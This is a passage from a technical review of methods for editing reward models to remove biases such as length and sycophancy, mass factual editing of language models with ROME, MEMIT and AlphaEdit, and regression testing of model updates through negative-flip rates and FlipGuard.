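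In AllenAI's model, removing the direction raised agreement with wrong suggestions on math questions from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered agreement with correct ones from 96.3% to 27.6%. The direction must therefore have encoded more than a fixed bonus for agreeing.

### Choosing the strength of an edit

The right strength differs between models, so later methods choose it separately for each. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edited the heads of eight reward models. For each model, they collected pairs in which the model had scored a flawed answer above a better one, for example an answer that cited fake legal authority. They then removed a direction for each of the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handled worst. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by an average of 21.1 points.

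The effects on other judgments were mixed. On the hard set of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, average accuracy rose in seven of the eight models. But one 3-billion-parameter model fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on math while its average rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. Another model fell from 44.2% to 37.1% on code while its average rose by five points. A developer who only required the average not to fall would have approved both. In Liu and colleagues' results, accuracy on the flaws they did not target fell in three models, by up to 1.9 points, although they write that it improved in all eight. They also consulted RM-Bench when choosing the strength, so their results on it may be somewhat better than they would otherwise have been.

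**An accuracy budget.** Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, from September 2026, set an explicit limit on the damage. Like HARVE, their method changes only the reward head, whereas editing facts in a language model changes layers deeper inside it. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. An encoder learns to detect each attribute, mostly from measurable differences between answers, such as word counts, and from controlled rewrites. For each attribute, the method then calculates C, the direction in which the representation tends to move as the attribute increases, and edits the head with

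w′ = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C.

The edit is the same projection as before, with λ setting its strength. The method tries twelve values of λ from 0.125 to 2. Among those that lower accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by no more than two points, it keeps the one that changes scores the most. This is always the largest allowed λ, because the change in scores is proportional to λ. For a new dataset, the method picks up to four attributes that strongly affect the scores there and applies the same accuracy limit to the combined edit. This doesn't require labels showing which answers in the new dataset are better.

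A two-point budget is stricter than a five-point margin, but both limit only net losses. An edit that reversed 1,000 correct rankings and corrected 740 wrong ones would stay within the budget. The budget also applies to measured accuracy without allowing for sampling error, although this matters less with so many pairs.

The table shows average accuracy across five reward models on three tests of bias. For comparison, it includes results from further training on extra preference pairs constructed to reduce bias.

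| Test | Original | Further training | BiasReducer | Gain from BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard set | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% | 8.3 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 18.0 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 6.9 points |

These gains are large, but the tests are poorly suited to detecting overcorrection. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. If an edit made the model start choosing the shorter answer even when the longer one was better, as in the two-dimensional example, it would not lower the score on this test.

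In one of BiasReducer's own experiments, a developer who chose λ using only the two bias tests would have picked the more damaging edit. With λ fixed at 1, the edit improved the 8-billion-parameter model GRM-8B by 22.8 points on RM-Bench and 22.0 on Arena-StyleConflict. With λ chosen under the budget, the gains were only 9.2 and 8.4 points, presumably because the full-strength edit had lowered accuracy on the held-out pairs too much.

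The appendix reports no results on an ordinary preference benchmark such as RewardBench 2, so the budget is the only evidence of how much the edits hurt performance on ordinary preferences. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of the budget each edit used. Since the method picks the strongest permitted edit, the loss may often have been close to two points. The appendix does break down the RM-Bench results by subject, where losses were small. For example, InternLM2-7B fell from 66.8% to 65.9% on math. But the RM-Bench pairs also favor an edit that penalizes style.

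### Corrections that redirect a bias

An edit that removes a bias from the reward model can also create a new one in the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They tested no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, using four random seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
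|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence also became a less reliable sign of whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a penalty on length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favor confident answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. This experiment penalized length directly and did not edit the reward model's head, but an edit could have the same effect.

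They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule this out. In their construction, the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and true quality, and the edit removes length exactly. Suppose these features follow a normal distribution with variance 1 among the reference policy's answers. The ideal-policy formula then implies that rewarding length raises the average of every other feature by that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. Removing the reward for length therefore changes average quality by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality.

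When β is 0.5, quality rises by 1 if ρ is −0.5 and falls by 1 if ρ is 0.5. The test answers and their scores are identical in both cases, so the test results are the same, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. The same formula applies to confidence. If the reference policy's confident answers tend to be shorter, removing the reward for length makes the trained policy more confident.

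A developer can distinguish these cases by comparing policies optimized with the reward model before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For the optimization, it is enough to do a short training run or to sample many answers from each policy and keep the one that scores highest. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none included all the necessary evidence. Even a full report would miss changes in qualities that nobody chose to measure.

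They applied part of this check to two published corrections for length, selecting the best of many sampled answers with five reward models. One was a calibration curve that had reduced the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer models now penalized length, three of them more strongly than they had originally favored or penalized it. The other was Fein and colleagues' edit, which improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. For ordinary chat prompts, it used a direction found from such prompts instead of the one from math problems. (The two papers share several authors.)

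BiasReducer also trained policies, which is stronger evidence than its bias tests. It trained each of two small language models with both the original and edited versions of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers to 100 new prompts. With the edited version, the share of needlessly long answers fell from 74% to 58% for one policy and from 70% to 55% for the other. Sycophantic answers fell from 8% to 4% and from 11% to 3%, and quality was about the same or slightly better. Claude also labeled answers that expressed unsupported confidence, the problem most likely to increase when a reward stops favoring length, but the paper doesn't report those results.

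## Making thousands of factual edits to a language model

Removing a bias from a reward model usually takes only a few edits, but researchers have made thousands of successive edits to a language model, each changing one fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. This is the best-measured case of making many small changes to one network, because every edit has a known target and researchers can check afterward which other answers changed.

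### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network were decisive when the model processed the last token of the name.

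Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in such a layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads the subject's name, and the value Wk carries what the model recalls about that subject. To change a fact, ROME computes the subject's key k\* and searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that k\* produces v\*. Many changes would do this, so ROME picks the one that disturbs the outputs for old keys least, measured by squared error:

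Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

ROME estimates C, the sum of kkᵀ over the old keys, from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Δ by k\* gives v\* − Wk\*, so the edited matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions common among the old keys.

ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. With the old keys as the columns of K₀, and the new keys and values as the columns of K₁ and V₁, it minimizes

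‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖².

The first term is the damage to old outputs and the second is the error on the new facts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

The keys a model learned in pretraining are unknown, so MEMIT estimates K₀K₀ᵀ as the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by a constant that sets the weight of the old facts. It also spreads each change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective, in which ROME requires an exact fit to the new fact and MEMIT allows some error.

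For example, a layer might have two inputs and one output, and K₀K₀ᵀ might be a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. A new key (0.6, 0.8) has to raise the output by 1.

| Method | Change in weights | Output for new key | Output for old key (1, 0) | Output for old key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (0.10, 1.18) | +1.00 | +0.10 | +1.18 |
| MEMIT | (0.04, 0.48) | +0.40 | +0.04 | +0.48 |

Both methods put most of the change where the old keys are weak. MEMIT does less damage but writes only 40% of the new value.

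In the MEMIT paper's largest test, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, received 10,000 false facts from the CounterFact dataset in one batch. Afterward it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the facts and 88.6% of rephrased prompts. The test also covered neighboring facts, which are about similar subjects and should stay the same. The model favored the right answer on 83.5% of these before the edits and 73.7% after, so at least 9.8% of them were negative flips. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level because each measure compares the probabilities of two answers.

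### Early evidence of damage

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. The ROME editor wrote almost every new fact successfully until somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample. Then a single edit made the model forget nearly all the earlier edits and fail at ordinary language tasks. These results are mainly of historical interest now because they come from older models and early versions of the editors.

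The gradual decline before that point is closer to a silent change, because scores on neighboring facts and on four language tasks were already falling while new edits still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A developer who tested only the latest edit would have noticed nothing until the collapse. MEMIT lasted longer than ROME, reaching about 1,400 edits on GPT-J, and forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits.

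The sudden collapses were partly a software problem. Gupta and colleagues found that the edits that disabled a model did so even when applied first, and that they moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) likewise found single ROME edits that wrecked each of three language models. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the problem to inconsistent keys, some computed with random text before the subject's name and some without. If the two copies of k\* in ROME's denominator differ, the denominator can come close to zero, which can make the edit very large. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) corrected the code and then made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J without a collapse. Limiting the size of each update would probably have caught the faulty edits, but not the gradual decline.

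### AlphaEdit's null-space constraint

MEMIT trades off damage to old facts against success on new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead requires zero damage, by choosing an edit Δ to the layer's weights W such that ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ is the matrix of preserved keys. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for every preserved key stays the same however large the edit is. Gradient projection, by contrast, protects the old loss only for small steps.

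To find such changes, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. If an eigenvector u has eigenvalue zero, then ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0, so u is at right angles to every preserved key. Collecting these eigenvectors as the columns of U₀ gives the projection P = U₀U₀ᵀ, and any change of the form ΔP leaves the preserved outputs alone. AlphaEdit then minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

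The second term keeps the edit small. The third penalizes changes to facts from earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ, but does not rule those changes out.

In practice, the constraint is approximate. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the number of dimensions in a key, so there may be no direction orthogonal to all the keys. They therefore treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. The squared change in the layer's output, summed over the preserved keys, can then reach 0.01 × ‖ΔP‖². This limit is tiny for one small edit, but it grows a millionfold if 1,000 equal edits change the weights in the same direction. AlphaEdit also edits several layers, so a small error in one layer shifts the keys that reach the next.

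If the cutoff in the two-input example were high enough to treat the second direction as empty, AlphaEdit without the penalty on size would change the weights by (0, 1.25). It would store the new fact exactly and keep the output for the old key (1, 0), but the output for (0, 1) would rise by 1.25, more than with ROME.

Fang and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100:

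| Model and editor | New fact favored | Rephrased prompt | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

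AlphaEdit was far better than MEMIT on Llama 3. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already wrote new facts well, its main advantage was that it damaged neighboring facts less. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits, while other editors brought them close to zero.

Even so, Llama 3 got at least 21.6% of the neighboring facts right before the edits and wrong afterward. On ZsRE, a second dataset whose control questions are unrelated to the edits, accuracy on those questions barely changed, from 31.9% to 32.6%. The losses were therefore concentrated near the edited facts, where a test of unrelated questions would have missed them.

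### Whether the usual tests overstate success

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue that standard tests make editors look much better than they are. They used six editors to correct a model's wrong answers, applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Success averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

They also changed the test conditions one at a time for Llama 3 8B. The usual test relies on teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above. GRACE is an editor that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate lookup table.

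| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| Language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

The last change lowered the scores of ROME and MEMIT the most. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Some of this may be a general failure to stop generating text rather than a failed edit, but users would see the false additions either way.

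Successive edits did much worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models tested answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly or kept more than 2.8% of its answers to unrelated questions. These runs used a corrected version of ROME, so the results conflict with the 5,000 stable edits in *Rebuilding ROME*. The stricter test can't fully explain the conflict, because ROME scored no more than 11.4% even on the usual test. These runs also used different models, and stability on GPT-J may not carry over to them.

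GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but got at most 2.2% of the edited questions right. On Llama 2, a fine-tuning method called FT-M got 53.1% of the edits right but preserved only 7.2% of unrelated answers. The usual, more lenient test put preservation at 42.0%, so it also hid damage to old knowledge.

Evidence on whether larger batches help is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best with all the edits in one batch, though no method they tried got above 30% on 1,000 edits in a single batch. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), earlier editing methods degraded more with ten facts per step than with one. The ten-fact test wrote 5,000 facts over 500 steps, so part of the extra damage could come from writing more facts.

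### Newer tests of AlphaEdit and its rivals

Yang and colleagues' main experiments did not include AlphaEdit. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reran AlphaEdit with the original code and continued to 10,000 edits. Each table cell gives the share of new facts favored, then the score on neighboring facts.

| CounterFact edits | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8%, 89.5% | 15.7%, 83.4% |
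| 2,000 | 99.3%, 69.0% | 99.8%, 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0%, 49.5% | 48.3%, 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4%, 52.9% | 97.8%, 62.2% |

The results at 2,000 edits closely match the original results. By 5,000 edits, both models had fallen to the level of a coin toss. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but GPT-J's recovery by 10,000 edits is hard to explain that way. GPT-J's scores on general language tasks also declined only gradually, which would be surprising if the model had really broken down at 5,000. An error in that run or its evaluation is a plausible alternative, but the study does not establish which explanation is correct.

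The evidence of wider damage to Llama 3 8B is more consistent. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that only sound unsafe, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. None of the edits concerned safety, and a developer who tested only factual knowledge would have missed this change.

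In the reproduction, edited models also produced incoherent text, even where their probability scores matched those in the original paper. Replacing the faulty text-generation code appeared to fix the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones. This resembles the gap that Yang and colleagues found, though Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out another software error.

AlphaEdit worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than on Gemma 2 2B. After 2,000 edits, Qwen favored 99.8% of the new facts, and its score on neighboring facts fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. Gemma favored just 45.3% of the new facts, and its accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute Gemma's poor results to a normalization step that follows the edited layer. This step could prevent the new value from having its intended effect, but it can't by itself explain the drop in ZsRE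 accuracy, because normalizing an unchanged output gives an unchanged result.

Older editors also failed under successive edits in most other 2026 tests. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), MEMIT never scored above 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that models quickly lost general abilities over 500 free-text edits with existing editors, but stayed near their original accuracy on three language tasks with its own method. The newer editor in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) outperformed AlphaEdit over short sequences, but its overall score on Llama 3.1 8B also fell, from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

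Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that editing weights is the wrong approach. A model's internal representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. An edit that shifts a representation by 0.01 is negligible in a direction where it typically varies by 5, but is ten times the normal variation in a direction where it typically varies by 0.001. Their theorem proves that this relative distortion occurs, but doesn't show that later layers depend on the distorted directions. Their experiments are more direct evidence. Editing methods that changed weights consistently damaged core abilities, and a simple system that looked up new facts in an external store did better in every condition they tested.

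### What carries over to reward models

No published study appears to have tested ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit on a reward model. *CounterMoral* (2026) comes closest, testing ROME and other editors on the moral judgments of GPT-2 XL. That model generates text rather than scoring it, so the results wouldn't show whether an edited reward model still ranks other answers correctly.

The null-space constraint is easy to apply to a linear reward head. With head weights w, a pair's margin is w · d, where d is the better answer's representation minus the worse one's. If developers change w by δ and require δ · d = 0 for every protected pair, those margins stay exactly the same. This is AlphaEdit's constraint with the difference vectors d as the keys. The rest of the reward model must stay frozen, because otherwise d would change too.

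However, protecting too many pairs can rule out every edit. If representations have 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 pairs with linearly independent differences leave no room for any change. Developers could ignore directions in which the protected pairs hardly differ, as AlphaEdit does, but small margins might then flip. For example, if a pair's difference d has a component of 0.1 along an ignored direction and the edit has a component of −3 along it, the margin falls by 0.3, which is enough to reverse the pair's ranking if its margin was 0.2.

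Choosing what to protect is harder still. ROME can look up a fact under the subject's name, but a judgment such as helpfulness depends on the whole prompt and answer, and no short list of keys covers it. Meng and colleagues note that even the facts "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, and that their method doesn't cover mathematical or procedural knowledge. Protecting a set of pairs about programming might do nothing to preserve the same standard of helpfulness in medical advice.

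These editors might suit a narrower job, such as correcting a reward model that favors answers containing an outdated fact. The results on neighboring facts are a reason to test pairs that closely resemble the edited ones, along with unrelated pairs and refusals, and to repeat the tests as edits accumulate. For a language model that acts as a judge, developers could instead store corrections as text and add only the relevant ones to the prompt. This avoids changing the weights, and keeping the list short should limit interference from extra rubric criteria.

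## Regression tests for model updates

However developers update a model, they can run regression tests, which repeat earlier checks on the new version to see whether anything that used to work now fails. The usual measure is the negative flip rate, which *MUSCLE* and most other studies give as a share of all test items. Some researchers instead divide by the number of items the old version got right. In the made-up update described earlier, this raises the rate from 6% to 7.5%, because the old version got only 800 of the 1,000 items right.

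The two definitions can rank updates in opposite orders. *MUSCLE* found negative flips on 2.0% of grade-school math problems when Phi 1.5 replaced Microsoft's Phi 1, and on 10.3% of questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. But Phi 1 had solved just 3.4% of the math problems, so its update lost 59% of the previously correct answers, compared with 14% for the Llama update. For validated behavior, it makes more sense to divide by the items that the old version got right, because this gives the share of accepted behavior that the update broke.

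### How common negative flips are

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, were the first to study negative flips in language tasks. A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. They updated classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, for tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items in four tasks, although average accuracy hardly changed in most of them. Switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy on the question task by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of items, eight times the net gain.

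Given the result for random seeds, retraining a reward model on its old data with a new seed will probably reverse some rankings. Developers can use the number of reversals as a baseline. When they add a new concept, only reversals beyond that baseline are evidence that the concept did damage.

*MUSCLE* reports negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, but the highest rates come from summaries, which it scored differently. On multiple-choice and math questions, about 2% to 12% of items flipped. Summaries have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how many words each one shared with a reference summary and counted any drop after the update as a flip. By this standard, 49% of the summaries scored lower in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, although the average score rose from 32.1 to 32.3. About half would score lower even if the two versions were equally good and differed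 only at random.

### Predicting which items will flip

If developers could predict which items an update would break, they could check those items by hand or keep sending similar requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that would allow such predictions. Their main tests covered five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. A sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was an extreme case because the new model was so much stronger. Sheng and Lu used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, math and programming.

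They scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen item that didn't flip. A useless signal scores 0.5. The table compares the new model's confidence in its answer with likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Each range covers the five main updates.

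| Benchmark | Confidence, items the old model got right | Confidence, all items | Drift, items the old model got right | Drift, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 | – | – |
| GSM8K (easier math) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.51–0.65 | 0.51–0.64 |
| MATH (harder math) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 | 0.54–0.80 | 0.52–0.76 |
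| MBPP (programming) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.51–0.72 |

Confidence predicted flips well on multiple-choice questions when the researchers already knew which ones the old model had answered correctly. Without those labels, it was only slightly better than chance, probably because a model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong, which are not flips. Adding drift to confidence improved predictions on MATH for three of the five updates and helped most often on programming, but the best signal varied by update. Combining several signals that compare the two versions rarely beat the best one alone. The HumanEval results are the least certain because each update caused only 10 to 17 flips.

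Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This can backfire because the old model gets some of those requests wrong. Only one of the three examples they describe had a clear net gain, 1.8 points on HumanEval for an update of Google's Gemma. That gain is three problems out of 164, and they chose the signal after seeing the results. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* uses a safer procedure for a similar decision. It sets the threshold for declining to answer by measuring how many correct answers the threshold would lose on held-out images.

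### Training against negative flips

A common remedy is distillation, which trains the new model to match the old model's output probabilities. Xie and colleagues applied it only to training examples that the new model was flipping at that point in training. They also tried an ensemble, in which five new models vote. The table shows average negative flip rates over seven tasks.

| Update | No remedy | Distillation | Ensemble |
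|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Larger model | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The ensemble works without using the old model. Many flips come from random variation in a single training run, and voting averages those out. When developers add a concept, the greater danger is that the new data reverses an earlier judgment in every run, and an ensemble can't be expected to prevent that. An ensemble of five models also takes five times as much compute to run.

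*MUSCLE* continues training the new model's adapter by distilling from both the old and new versions. At each token, the teacher is the new version if the current prediction is right and the old version if it is wrong. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1%, the best result at about a 40% reduction, and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. For Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. The method helped least when the old version was much weaker, which makes sense because a weak model provides little useful information to distill.

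**Interpolating weights.** A developer can also average the old and new weights after training, as *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* does with

θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new,

where θ stands for all the model's weights and α is between 0 and 1. A higher α keeps the model closer to the old version. The experiments used text classifiers, and every update trained on old and new data together. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the negative flip rate over all items.

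| Update | Restart from the pretrained model | Continue from the old weights | Interpolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice commands, more data | 83.4%, 3.3% | 83.2%, 2.8% | 83.4%, 1.4% |
| Banking questions, more data | 86.2%, 3.0% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 85.5%, 0.8% |
| News topics, more data | 88.0%, 3.4% | 88.3%, 2.4% | 88.0%, 1.5% |
| Voice commands, new classes | 83.9%, 3.2% | 83.8%, 2.4% | 83.2%, 1.4% |
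| Banking questions, new classes | 86.5%, 2.8% | 86.3%, 1.8% | 86.0%, 1.0% |
| News topics, new classes | 87.9%, 3.5% | 87.9%, 4.2% | 87.6%, 3.6% |

Compared with restarting, interpolation cut flips by more than half in five of the six cases, with little or no loss of accuracy. The new model must have started from the old weights, because averaging the old model's weights with a restarted model's gives poor accuracy. Distillation and elastic weight consolidation came close to interpolation in several cases, but developers have to retrain the model to adjust the strength of either method, whereas they can try different values of α for interpolation in minutes.

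Of these updates, adding a class is the most similar to adding a concept, and interpolation didn't help with it for news topics. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new classes crowd the old ones and shrink the margins between them, which makes old answers easier to reverse. Its method protects the old margins but may leave the new classes poorly learned.

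The classifier results may not carry over to reward models, but the arithmetic is simple for a linear reward head. In the earlier two-feature example, training on a pair about warmth raised the warmth weight from 0.2 to 0.65, which reversed an old ranking. Averaging the two weights gives 0.425. The old pair's margin is then 0.5 − 0.425 = 0.075, so its ranking is correct again, and the new pair is still ranked correctly with a margin of 0.425.

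### FlipGuard

In preference training, there is often no right answer to compare with, so developers need another way to recognize a flip. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, compare the policy with its own earlier version from before preference training. With DPO, they assume a flip when the preferred answer y has become less probable by more than a small threshold ε:

log π_old(y) − log π(y) > ε.

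With PPO, where the policy writes its own answers, they assume a flip when a reward model scores the old policy's answer more than ε above the new policy's. Training then minimizes

preference loss − γ A log π(y),

where A is 1 if there is a flip and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.005 or 0.01. For PPO, y is the old policy's answer whenever A is 1. The extra term raises the probability of y and disappears once the flip is gone, so the policy can still change freely on other prompts.

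This addresses a weakness of DPO, which can increase the margin between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less probable. If the preferred answer's probability falls to a tenth of its earlier value, its log-probability drops by 2.3, far more than the highest threshold Zhu and colleagues tried, which was 0.2.

The tests of the method used four datasets, and GPT-4 Turbo was one of the judges. A negative flip here means the judge preferred the old policy's answer, and a win means it preferred the new policy's answer. Each table cell gives negative flips first, then wins.

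| Dataset | DPO | DPO with the extra term on every pair | DPO with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 39.9%, 35.4% | 32.2%, 41.5% | 31.9%, 45.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 32.2%, 50.0% | 36.0%, 42.8% | 28.3%, 44.1% |
| Summaries | 48.2%, 27.2% | 34.1%, 51.8% | 23.1%, 56.8% |
| CValues (Chinese) | 53.6%, 28.7% | 41.9%, 45.0% | 28.0%, 51.4% |

FlipGuard reduced flips on every dataset, including with PPO, where they fell by 2 to 15 points. But on HH-RLHF, wins also fell, from 50.0% to 44.1%, and ties rose from 18% to 28%. By this judge, the policy lost less often partly because it improved less often. With Llama 3 70B as a second judge, wins rose on the same dataset.

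The same experiments show how an average can hide a large loss on one benchmark. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the average score on six general benchmarks fell only from 60.5% to 58.6%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.9% to 5.5%. A large gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, offset much of that loss in the average. With FlipGuard, GSM8K accuracy was 24.7%. Applying the extra term to every pair gave 24.0%, so the check for flips contributed little to the improvement.

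The PPO version relies on the reward model to detect flips. If that reward model has forgotten something in a recent update, it may miss the resulting flips in the policy. Developers could use the old reward model for this check on prompts that the new concept shouldn't affect.

### Building a test set for a reward model

A regression test for a reward model needs labeled pairs for every validated concept, with separate results for each concept. Developers should save the old model's score margins along with the labels, because a concept can lose influence before any ranking changes. Some pairs should consist of answers from the current policy, because Razin and colleagues warn that these may differ a lot from benchmark answers.

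Developers can save effort by focusing on pairs that are likely to flip. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that items on which both versions agree add nothing to a test for a drop in accuracy. By removing items that were unlikely to flip, they cut the MMLU-Pro benchmark almost in half and kept most of the flips. For a reward model, the pairs most likely to flip are those with small margins under the old model. But testing only those would be risky, because Sheng and Lu found that the old model's confidence predicted flips well on MMLU-Pro (AUROC 0.74 to 0.84) and poorly on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64). A random sample of the other pairs should therefore stay in the test. Removing stable pairs also makes losses look larger. If half the pairs are removed and none of them would have flipped, a one-point loss on the full set becomes a two-point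 loss.

The test also needs pairs in which the new concept favors one answer and an old concept favors the other. A new concept is most likely to do harm in these conflicts, but ordinary pairs may contain few of them. For example, developers who add warmth could pair a curt, accurate answer with a series of warm answers whose errors get worse, from a misspelled name to a dangerous drug dose. They would decide beforehand how serious an error must be for the accurate answer to score higher. If the updated reward model needs a more serious error than the old one did before it prefers the accurate answer, it gives accuracy less weight, even if it still gets the extreme cases right.

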